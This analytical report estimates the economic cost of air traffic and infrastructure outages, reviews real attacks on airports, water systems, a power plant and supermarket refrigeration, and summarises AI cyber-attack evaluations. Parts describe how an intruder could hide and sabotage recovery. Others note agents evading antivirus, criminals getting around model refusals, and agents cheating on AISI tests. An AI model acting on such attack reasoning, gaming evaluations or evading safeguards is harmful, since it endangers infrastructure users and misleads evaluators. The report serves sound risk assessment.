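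The CrowdStrike failure shows how much disruption depends on the airlines' own systems. Other large American airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta's crew-scheduling system failed, and the airline kept cancelling flights after the faulty update was gone. Southwest Airlines had a similar breakdown in the winter holidays of 2022 and cancelled 16,900 flights, according to Bloomberg's *US flight cancellations top 17,000 in worst tech-related outage*. That is close to the number cancelled after the nationwide ground stop in 2026, although only one airline's systems had failed. A criminal might therefore be able to strand a very large number of passengers without attacking air traffic control.

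### What the November outage cost

Passengers probably bore most of the cost. Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, estimated that the ground stop cost travellers more than $1.9 billion between 13 and 16 November. *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* (Mathews, 2026) attributes almost $1.6 billion of this to cancellations and $378 million to delays. The firm counted lost time, hotels, meals, ground transport and the value of abandoned trips, and subtracted the delays and cancellations of a normal day. It described its estimate as conservative.

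Dividing $1.6 billion by the firm's count of 20,000 cancellations gives about $80,000 per cancelled flight. The Straits Times's figures work out to about 83 disrupted passengers per cancellation, so the cost is a little under $1,000 per passenger. That seems plausible for a lost day and a hotel night, although the 1.5 million disrupted passengers may include some whose flights were only delayed.

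Estimates of the airlines' losses vary by a factor of about three. *Ground Stop Could Cost Airlines $345 Million* (Ryan, 2026) reports an estimate of $345 million for major carriers. The investment firm Raymond James put the loss at more than $1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. Its estimates for American, Delta and United total $318 million at the low end and $827 million at the high end, so $1 billion for all the airlines it studied is probably near the top of its range.

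Adding the airlines' losses to the passengers' gives roughly $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion. The true total could be slightly lower, because refunds that airlines lose go back to passengers, or higher, because the sum leaves out cargo, airports and cancelled meetings. This fits Duffy's statement, in Claims Journal's *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost 'Billions of Dollars,' Duffy Says* (2026), that the stop cost the economy "billions of dollars", though he gave no detailed calculation.

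Costs from other outages suggest a lower figure. In 2014 a contract worker set fire to an air traffic control facility near Chicago. Groups Today's *Chicago Air Traffic Control Fire Cost* reports nearly 3,900 cancellations and an estimated $123 million in lost economic activity by passengers, or about $31,500 per cancelled flight. At that rate, 18,000 to 20,000 cancellations would cost about $600 million, or around $800 million adjusted for inflation. The British failure cost about £37,500 to £50,000 per cancelled flight, which would put the American outage at about $0.9 billion to $1.3 billion.

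The estimates differ mainly because they count different losses, and the value of passengers' time makes the biggest difference. A reasonable range for the November outage is therefore $600 million to $2.9 billion, and the upper part of that range is more likely if lost time counts as damage.

### How long an outage would need to last

Dividing a larger threshold by the combined estimate of $2.2 billion to $2.9 billion gives the number of such outages needed to reach it. This assumes that each outage costs the same as the first. It also counts lost time and revenue as damage, which SB 53's definition may not.

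A complete closure would cancel very roughly 33,000 flights a day, based on Cirium's figures. If each cancelled flight costs passengers $80,000 and airlines $17,000 to $50,000, the closure would cost about $3.2 billion to $4.3 billion a day.

Long partial disruptions cost much less per day. During the 2025 government shutdown, a shortage of controllers led the FAA to order airlines to cut flights at 40 airports. The trade group Airlines for America estimated in its *News Updates* that a 10% cut would cost $285 million to $580 million a day. According to CAPA's *A4A estimates economic impact of up to USD580m per day* (2025), this excludes passengers' time, reduced bookings and refunds. Tourism Economics' *Impacts of the 2025 US Government Shutdown on Travel* (2025) put the total loss from the shutdown's effect on travel at $6.1 billion, or about $137 million a day.

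| Disruption | Cost | To reach $1 billion | To reach $10 billion | To reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the November 2026 outage | $2.2–2.9 billion each | 1 outage | 4–5 outages | 35–46 outages |
| Complete closure of US airspace | $3.2–4.3 billion a day | 6–8 hours | 2–3 days | 23–31 days |
| 10% cut at 40 airports | $285–580 million a day | 2–4 days | 17–35 days | 6–12 months |
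| Disruption like the 2025 shutdown | $137 million a day | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years |

An outage lasting a single afternoon could reach the first threshold. IATA's *Air Traffic Control Delays in the US* (2026) estimates that FAA-related delays cost airlines and passengers $10.9 billion between 2015 and 2025, or about $1 billion a year. The November outage may have cost as much as two or three years of those delays.

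The second threshold would require either several separate outages or a complete closure lasting two or three days. The United States closed its airspace to airlines for that long after the attacks of September 2001. The third would require about a month without any flights, which is much harder to imagine because the FAA could reopen parts of the system, use wider spacing between aircraft, and allow flights where radar and radio still worked.

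The figures for a complete closure are probably too high for anything longer than a few days, because some people would drive, take a train or meet by video, and many would stop booking flights, so fewer would be stranded. In April 2010, volcanic ash from Iceland closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days and stopped about 100,000 flights. Oxford Economics put the worldwide loss of economic output at about $5 billion, roughly half the $9.7 billion implied by a cost of $97,000 per flight. That estimate is in 2010 prices and mostly leaves out the value of lost leisure time, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, a month without air cargo could interrupt supplies of medicines and machine parts, and the cost per flight doesn't include those losses.

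### What an attacker could do differently

Small faults in the American network are common, but very few stop flights nationwide. Bedford told Congress that the network breaks somewhere every day, usually without disrupting flights. According to Associated Press' *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (2026), L3Harris had installed the same type of router in 68 earlier projects. The country has had only three nationwide ground stops in the past 25 years, one of them in response to the September 2001 attacks. An attacker who disabled one site at random would therefore probably cause at most a local delay.

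But an attacker doesn't have to choose at random. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reported that Duffy told senators his department had expected work at the remote Arkansas site to have little or no effect on national airspace. If the network's operators didn't know which site mattered, an attacker might not know either, and experimenting to find out would risk discovery. Someone with months of hidden access could still learn more about the network than an accident would reveal.

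The technician in Arkansas was also authorised to be there and was already working on equipment connected to radar and radio. An outsider would first have to gain access to that equipment. The outage doesn't show how often a person or an AI agent would succeed, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of success in the repeated-attempts formula.

An attack could differ most from these accidents during repair. Nobody was hiding the router fault, and the trouble stopped once L3Harris had blocked two sites. An intruder could hide, wait for engineers to restore the system and disrupt it again, or destroy the backups before starting. Even if the intruder did nothing after the first disruption, the ground stop could last longer because the FAA would need to check other equipment before trusting it. If that took three days instead of five hours, and the FAA kept all flights grounded throughout,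 the cost could pass $10 billion.

Slow detection in past accidents makes this more worrying. An outage in November 2009 also began with a router that a technician had set up incorrectly, and an FAA report found that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed. The FAA then introduced new procedures, but Bedford now says he doesn't think they worked. If monitoring was too poor to locate a router sending hundreds of messages a second, locating an intruder who was trying to stay hidden might take much longer. An attack that grounded flights would at least be obvious, and the FAA could bring in far more help than it needed for a faulty router.

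None of these outages caused a collision, but they didn't involve the most dangerous kind of failure, in which controllers receive false data and don't realize it. In November 2026 controllers could see that their data were unreliable and stopped accepting departures. The British system shut itself down to avoid passing wrong information to controllers. The four outages therefore offer almost no evidence about how likely false data would be to cause a collision.

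## What attacks by people have done to airports and utilities

In recent years, attackers have disrupted airport check-in, water systems, a power plant and supermarket refrigeration. Unlike accidents, which show how much harm an outage does, these attacks show what people have managed to cause on purpose. Nobody has established that AI played a part in any of them, so they are a useful baseline for judging what an AI agent would add.

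### The attack on airport check-in software

On the night of Friday 19 September 2025, check-in and boarding systems failed at several European airports, including Brussels, Berlin, Heathrow and Dublin, after an attack on a shared supplier, Collins Aerospace, a subsidiary of the American company RTX. The airports all used Collins's MUSE software, which lets airlines check in passengers, handle bags and board flights.

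The airports switched to manual check-in when self-service kiosks and bag-drop machines stopped working. Bloomberg Government's *Europe Air Travel Snarls Continue After Cyberattack* (2025) reports that this slowed the flow of passengers. In Brussels, staff could check in and board passengers only by hand, according to Michigan Public's *Cyberattack disrupts check-in systems at major European airports* (2025), while Berlin's airport cut its connections to the supplier. At Heathrow, British Airways used a backup system, and the airport said the "vast majority" of flights were operating.

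By Sunday morning, airlines had cancelled nearly 40 departures and more than 30 arrivals at the affected airports, according to B2B News' *Cyberattack disrupts major European airports* (2025). Brussels had the most trouble and asked airlines to cancel about half of Monday's departures because Collins had not yet supplied a secure version of the software. The disruption was small compared with the ground stop of November 2026, when airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights on the first day.

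Recovery took most of a week, and longer in some places. More than a thousand computers were corrupted, according to an internal Heathrow memo reported by the BBC and cited by Sumsub (2025), an identity-verification company. On Wednesday 24 September, Collins was still restoring the software and Berlin was having difficulties, according to Insurance Journal's *Collins Aerospace Working on Restoring Software for Airlines Hit by Cyberattack* (2025). Brussels began installing a replacement system that week, also from Collins.

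The European Union's cybersecurity agency said the attackers had used ransomware, and RTX later confirmed this to American financial regulators. British police arrested a man in his forties and released him on bail while they continued their investigation. The head of Ireland's cybersecurity centre said officials knew which ransomware it was and believed they knew the group that supplied it, but did not know which of the group's customers had carried out the attack. The use of ransomware strongly suggests the motive was money, but investigators don't appear to have said publicly who was responsible or whether anyone paid.

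In October 2025 a gang called Everest claimed that it had broken into systems supporting MUSE without locking any computers, and that Collins had caused the outage itself by shutting down its servers. Its account contradicts RTX and the European agency and fits poorly with a thousand corrupted computers, and a gang has its own reasons for blaming the victim. But victims sometimes make an outage worse by disconnecting their systems, as Berlin's airport did on a smaller scale.

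Air traffic control kept working because controllers don't use check-in software. Rolls-Royce, the engine maker, describes check-in as a business process rather than a system critical to flight or safety. Airlines cancelled flights because they couldn't get people and bags on board in time, but aircraft already in the air could land as usual. An attacker inside MUSE would probably have had to break into a different organisation to reach a controller's screen. The attackers gained access and caused lasting disruption, which are two of the conditions for a serious outage, but they did not reach the systems that keep aircraft apart.

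### Water systems and a power plant

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers tampered with equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's IT agency counted every system where investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, so the figure includes towns whose water supply was never disrupted.

The worst effects were in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that the attackers shut down the controls for the city's well and treatment plant. Workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours, but the water tower kept the taps running. The tower usually holds enough water for two days, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

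Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer pumping stations. Its crews disconnected them and ran the equipment by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept services running, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026).

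Other states soon reported similar attacks. Michigan found nine affected systems, all of which kept operating safely, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Some utilities elsewhere fared worse. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects, and warns that low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported that some utilities had told customers to boil their water and that others had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period. CISA counted over 100 targeted water systems that July (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*), and later reports put the number of affected states at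 12 or more.

These attacks seem to have required little skill. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, said the attackers had picked small utilities whose controllers were reachable from the internet and still had their default passwords. He called them "very low-hanging fruit" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which could let an attacker reuse a method that had worked once. An AI agent might attack more of these utilities at once, but people can already do this kind of damage without one, so the harm would be hard to call "net new" in OpenAI's sense.

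False data is a more serious danger for a waterworks than an outage that staff can see, because the utility might go on pumping badly treated water while everything looks normal. Four days before the Minnesota attacks, American agencies expanded a warning about Iranian-linked hackers who had altered the readings on operators' screens and disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. Officials have not publicly connected that campaign to Minnesota.

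The best-known reported attempt to poison a water supply is doubtful. Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure* describes how an unauthorised user in Oldsmar, Florida, raised the level of sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million in 2021 before an operator reversed the change. A former city manager has since said that an employee probably did it by mistake.

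Hackers also reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days in July 2026. The Telegraph first reported the attack in August. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name. A government source quoted in Business Today's *Landmark hit* called the site "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity", and its loss had no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply.

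The government has not explained how the attackers got in or what they damaged. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said four days might be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. He was more concerned about whether the attackers could have moved from the plant to other parts of the grid, and the length of the outage doesn't show whether they could.

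Recovery times vary widely. Braham recovered in 90 minutes because it had a working backup and a single plant to fix. Stryker, a large maker of medical equipment, needed two to three weeks after an attack on its office systems in March 2026. Office computers may be easier to restore, but a large company has far more of them, and an attacker may have wrecked many at once.

### Refrigerators in French supermarkets

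The attack on French supermarkets caused the most direct physical damage. Overnight from Sunday 11 October 2026, attackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers and started long defrost cycles, which heated the food inside. Some units reached 50°C and stayed hot for about six hours, according to NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C*.

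The retailers counted at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, more than 100 Coopérative U stores and 80 Carrefour supermarkets among those affected, according to Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* later put the total at 700. Danfoss, a Danish company that made some of the controllers, said most of the affected equipment was obsolete and no longer received security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

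Paris prosecutors said the attack had also started fires. Intermarché's owner said it knew of smoke but no fires at its own stores, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*. Both could be true, since the attack affected several other chains.

The cost is uncertain. Intermarché's chief executive thought the attack could cost tens of millions of euros nationwide in a single day. One Intermarché manager in Normandy had his store's equipment running again the same day and threw away €3,000 worth of food. If all 700 stores lost that much, the total would be €2.1 million. Losses of €20 million would mean an average of nearly €29,000 per store, which is possible if larger stores lost much more food and the figure also includes damaged equipment and lost sales. Even €50 million would be far below the $1 billion threshold in California's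 SB 53.

Attacks on retailers' business systems have cost more. In 2025 hackers disrupted the online services of the British retailer Marks & Spencer for four months, contributing to an estimated £300 million fall in its operating profit. An attack on another British chain, the Co-op, cost it more than £200 million in sales. Both attacks were reportedly extortion attempts. A criminal can do more financial damage, and has a better chance of a ransom, by keeping a large company from trading for months than by overheating its freezers, even though overheated freezers are more alarming than a broken website.

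### Who carried out the attacks

Governments have confirmed much less about the attackers than headlines suggest. The fullest official account is of the Collins Aerospace attack, and even there nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

| Attack | Official position | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace, September 2025 | Ransomware, with one arrest but no named culprit | The Everest gang claimed a break-in |
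| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | No public attribution by the FBI or the state | Unnamed US officials said intelligence agencies thought Iran was likely responsible |
| British power plant, July 2026 | A minister confirmed the incident without naming a culprit | The Telegraph's sources suspected hackers linked to Iran |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Investigation opened, no attribution | No public claim of responsibility |

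The case for Iranian involvement in the water attacks is circumstantial but fairly strong. The United States and Iran were at war, Iranian groups had attacked similar equipment before, and the attackers in July made no ransom demands, according to Contractor. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that two groups with Iranian links claimed "the attack on Minnesota" in August. Such claims alone are weak evidence, because a group can gain attention by taking credit for someone else's work. Minnesota's officials saw similarities in the timing and methods of the attacks but could not say whether one attacker was behind them all.

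Of the four attacks, only the one on Collins Aerospace clearly resembles the profit-seeking attacks that are the focus of this report. Alex Orleans, an analyst at the email-security company Sublime Security, thinks Iran mainly wants to unsettle Americans and impress its own leaders. An attacker with those aims might be satisfied with a brief outage in a town of 1,700, even though it would have earned a criminal nothing.

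### Attacks on air traffic control

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a cyberattack halting a national air traffic control service. Officials found no sign of a cyberattack behind the November 2026 ground stop, which FBI cyber teams had helped investigate from the start, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*.

Attackers have caused smaller failures. In March 1997 a teenager disabled a telephone company's computer in Massachusetts, which cut off the phones and the main radio transmitter at Worcester airport's control tower for about six hours. According to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, a virus spread from the FAA's office networks in 2006 and forced the agency to shut down some of its air traffic control systems in Alaska. In 2024 hackers broke into the office systems of Germany's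 air traffic control company, but flights continued normally.

The two American incidents are old and each affected a limited area, so they are weak evidence of how well a modern national network would hold up. They do show that attackers can reach air traffic control. The teenager in Massachusetts attacked the phone company the tower relied on rather than the tower itself, much as the attackers in 2025 reached airports through Collins Aerospace.

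### False positions from satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation is the main observed case of false data reaching aircraft. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals with radio noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with imitation signals, so the receiver calculates a wrong position that may look normal. Most interference happens near conflicts, such as around the Black Sea, the Baltic and the Middle East, where armed forces are usually trying to confuse drones and missiles rather than airliners.

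Both kinds of interference grew quickly in the first half of the 2020s. The airline association IATA found that the number of times aircraft lost the GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, a network of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Most of the affected flights reached their destinations without serious trouble.

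Crews cope by relying on other instruments. Airliners carry inertial systems, which calculate the aircraft's position from its own movements, without an outside signal. Pilots can also use radio beacons on the ground, or ask a controller with radar to direct them. Before entering an area with known interference, they may set the aircraft's computers to ignore satellite positions, so that false ones don't corrupt the rest of the navigation system.

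The effects of spoofing can last after the aircraft has left the affected area. Spoofing may reset clocks or set off a false warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A crew that hears many false warnings may be slower to respond to a real one. In 2023 the crew of a business jet reported nearly flying into Iranian airspace without permission after spoofing disrupted their navigation.

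Controllers can receive the false position as well, because many aircraft broadcast whatever position their satellite receivers calculate. Radar, where it is available, and the onboard collision-avoidance system still provide independent checks. Thousands of flights have been spoofed without a known mid-air collision, which is encouraging evidence that these checks work. It is weaker evidence that they would protect against a deliberate attack on two particular aircraft, since most spoofers were not trying to make airliners collide.

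Interference requires a radio transmitter within range of the aircraft, so an AI agent would need a human accomplice or control of a transmitter that someone had already installed.

### Failed attacks, secret attacks and restraint

Public case reports leave out most failed attacks, because a company that blocks an intruder rarely announces it. Without knowing how many attacks fail, nobody can work out the chance that one succeeds. Illinois officials made an exception in the week after the November 2026 ground stop, when they said that employees had blocked an attempted attack on the Algonquin Dam. Hindustan Times' *Illinois investigates apparent cyberattack on Algonquin Dam on Fox River* reports that the officials gave no details of the systems involved.

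Some successful attacks are missing too. The British power plant was far too small for its operator to be legally required to report the attack, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, and the public learned of it from a newspaper about a month later. An intruder who causes no outage is even easier to miss. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, has warned that Iran, Russia and North Korea seek access to American infrastructure that they could use in a future crisis. If they already have it, the most dangerous break-ins may not have disrupted anything yet.

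Attackers may also have chosen to do less damage than they could. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said in November 2026 that Iranian attacks had "historically been localized" and had done minimal damage to poorly protected industrial sites, according to Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Iran might lack the skill to do more, which a capable AI agent could provide. Or it might fear retaliation, in which case a better tool would make less difference until Iran's leaders decided they had less to lose.

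## What controlled tests show about AI attack skills

Researchers test whether an AI agent could supply skills that an attacker lacks by building a target, telling an agent to attack it and recording how far the agent gets. By May 2026, one AI model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish and completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, though nobody was defending either target.

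### How researchers measure attack skills

The simplest test is an isolated challenge, often called capture the flag. The agent must exploit a weakness in one small system to reach a hidden piece of text, the "flag", so a computer can score the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, grades its challenges by difficulty, and its expert level typically requires at least ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time.

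The model would not necessarily succeed 73% of the time against a real company, because in an isolated challenge someone has already decided where the weakness is and what counts as success. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Controlled to the Wild* that an agent facing a realistic target also has to explore, choose what to pursue and separate real weaknesses from false leads. They still consider isolated challenges useful for measuring particular skills. Most of them work for Ethiack, a security company.

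A cyber range tests more of those skills together, because the agent has to find its way through a simulated network of many computers. The AISI talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the agent may have to backtrack, or use something it learned in one part of the network to get into another.

Researchers also measure the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. They estimate that time for each task, run the model on all the tasks, and find the length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, which would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time than the expert.

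An agent that is 80% reliable on single tasks is much less reliable on an attack that needs many tasks in a row. If it must complete ten tasks and gets one try at each, its chance of finishing is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An agent that can retry will do much better, so the consequences of a failed attempt matter a lot.

### A 32-step attack on a company network

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside.

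In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a rate between 26% and 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on this range could therefore be due to chance, although the newer one also did better elsewhere.

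Even a 30% success rate could be enough for an attacker, since three independent attempts would give about a 66% chance of at least one success. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far less than 20 hours of an expert's pay. But neither model had finished the range, and a more capable one may cost more.

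### A simulated industrial control system

The range most relevant to infrastructure is Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it in April. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking operational technology, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

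This is direct evidence that an AI agent can carry an attack through ordinary computers and simulated industrial systems without human guidance. But it comes from a single test range, and real plants differ greatly in equipment and layout.

The result also matters more for larger utilities, which usually keep their controllers behind an office network. An agent that could cross that network would threaten utilities that unskilled attackers can't reach. Attackers didn't need this much skill to disrupt small water systems in July 2026, because the controllers were open to the internet.

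### Results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI published these range results before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, both in September 2026. As of 25 November, AISI's blog had no post on how either model performed on the ranges. The most detailed outside results for Astra come from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' attack skills and worked with OpenAI on the evaluation.

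One of Irregular's tests uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and a mobile device. It solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones, so the labels are a rough guide to difficulty at best. Neither model solved any "elite" challenge.

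On longer attacks with several stages, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol. Their scores on evasion tasks were nearly the same, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. An agent that gets better at breaking in but not at hiding would be most dangerous to organisations that don't watch their networks closely.

Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning those with strong protections. But according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), in tests by OpenAI's own experts, Astra broke out of the protected part of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. The two findings may be compatible, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the experts may have set the model up differently. Both concern individual products, whereas an airline or a power company also has staff who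 can respond to a break-in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model's most serious abilities depend on "the right tools and access".

### An independent test with decoys and defences

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in China, tested six AI models on harder networks, using two kinds of task. In the web tasks, the agent looked for 110 known weaknesses in 15 real web applications, as an attacker might when trying to get into a company from outside. In the network tasks, it received only an entry point and had to take over as much as it could of eight simulated company networks.

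Those networks contained 156 computers, 113 of them decoys that led nowhere. Some networks also had antivirus software, fake services designed to expose intruders, or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity. Agents had up to two hours per task. The table gives the share of targets each model compromised without hints, first averaged over three attempts and then counting any target it compromised at least once.

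| Model | Web, average | Web, at least once | Network, average | Network, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12% | 21% | 13% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

GPT-5.5 did best on both, but results varied a lot between attempts. It found 31 of the web weaknesses in total, but only 17 of them in more than one attempt. It was also much worse at finding weaknesses deep in an application, detecting 35% of those that took two interactions to reach and 11% of those that took six.

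On the network tasks, agents wasted effort on computers with no exploitable weakness and overlooked useful information. In one network, they broke into the company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords they needed to continue. PentestGPT-V2, a specialised security-testing tool, failed at the same point. An experienced human attacker would probably search the wiki first, because a company's documents often explain how its systems fit together. An agent would need to do the same to find out which of an airline's computers keep its flights moving.

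When antivirus software removed an agent's malicious file, the agent could alter the file and get back in. But agents repeatedly triggered the fake services and left warnings in the logs, so an attentive security team would have had good chances to catch them.

Giving GPT-5.5 more specific information about the weaknesses raised its average from 16% to 33% on the web tasks and from 32% to 46% on the network tasks. This suggests that a person who knows the target could make an agent much more effective, and that semi-autonomous attacks are currently more dangerous than fully autonomous ones.

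GPT-5.5's 32% on these networks can't be compared directly with its 3 finishes in 10 on The Last Ones, because the 32% is the share of targets it compromised, while the 3 in 10 counts only attacks that reached the end. Liu and colleagues left out phishing and attacks through a supplier, although an attack on a supplier disrupted European airports in 2025.

### How quickly the length of tasks is growing

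In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024 at 80% reliability. At the newer rate, the tasks models can complete would become nearly six times as long in a year, compared with nearly three times at the older rate.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a new, faster trend. It also warns against treating its fitted curve as a prediction or a fixed law.

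That caution is justified because the tasks can no longer show where Mythos Preview's limit is. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The February estimate is based on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a research non-profit that uses different tasks. Together, these results are good evidence of rapid growth, but the exact rate since April 2026 is uncertain.

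Even a reliable trend in task length would be little help in predicting when an agent could disrupt a particular service. A 20-hour task in a test network isn't equivalent to 20 hours of work inside a power company, where an attacker may have to spend weeks learning how the equipment operates before touching it.

### Why test scores can be too low

Most tests limit how much computing a model can use, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that it reads and writes. According to AISI, the limit rarely mattered until recently because models tended to get stuck and extra tokens didn't help. Newer models can often use extra tokens to recover from mistakes and try something else.

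AISI measured its doubling times with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. That is about $2 of computing at the cost of its Opus runs ($85 per 100 million tokens), and an attacker could easily spend more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated task length for the most advanced models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate calls for some caution because it is longer than the longest task AISI had described in May. The growth trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

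A low token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work an expert could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stops earlier can't show whether a model lacks the skill or just ran out of tokens.

Time limits can have the same effect. In Liu and colleagues' network tasks, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6 used more than 100 of their 120 minutes on average, so the limit probably cut some attempts short. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts, which the researchers left out of its score. A criminal who got around those refusals would have a more useful agent.

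AISI found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program and seeing whether it fails. An agent inside a real control network may not be able to test an attack safely before using it, and its first attempt could alert the staff. Extra computing might therefore help less there than in a cyber range.

Scores can also be too high if an agent cheats. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that reaches the goal by exploiting a fault in the test hasn't shown that it could attack a real network.

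### Differences between test ranges and real infrastructure

AISI's test ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI says it therefore can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It is building ranges with defences.

Even mediocre monitoring can stop many long attacks. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 2% chance of alerting someone who then shut the agent out. The agent would avoid detection about 52% of the time, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 31%. With a 5% chance per step, it would fall to about 12%. These detection chances are invented and assumed to be the same at every step. Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on the alerts in time, which a small water utility may not have the staff to do.

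Researchers also reset the network after each attempt, so the tests don't show how real victims react to a failed attack. An attacker who gets three attempts at one airline is therefore less likely to succeed than one who gets three attempts in a test, although a criminal can reduce this problem by attacking a different company each time.

Real infrastructure also contains old and unusual equipment. This may help an attacker get in, as it probably did with the obsolete refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets. But it can make the next stage harder, because an agent may know little about a machine that few people have written about. The agent would then have to find the manuals or experiment on live equipment, where tripping an alarm could end the attack. Success on Cooling Tower doesn't show how well a model would handle a controller it had never encountered.

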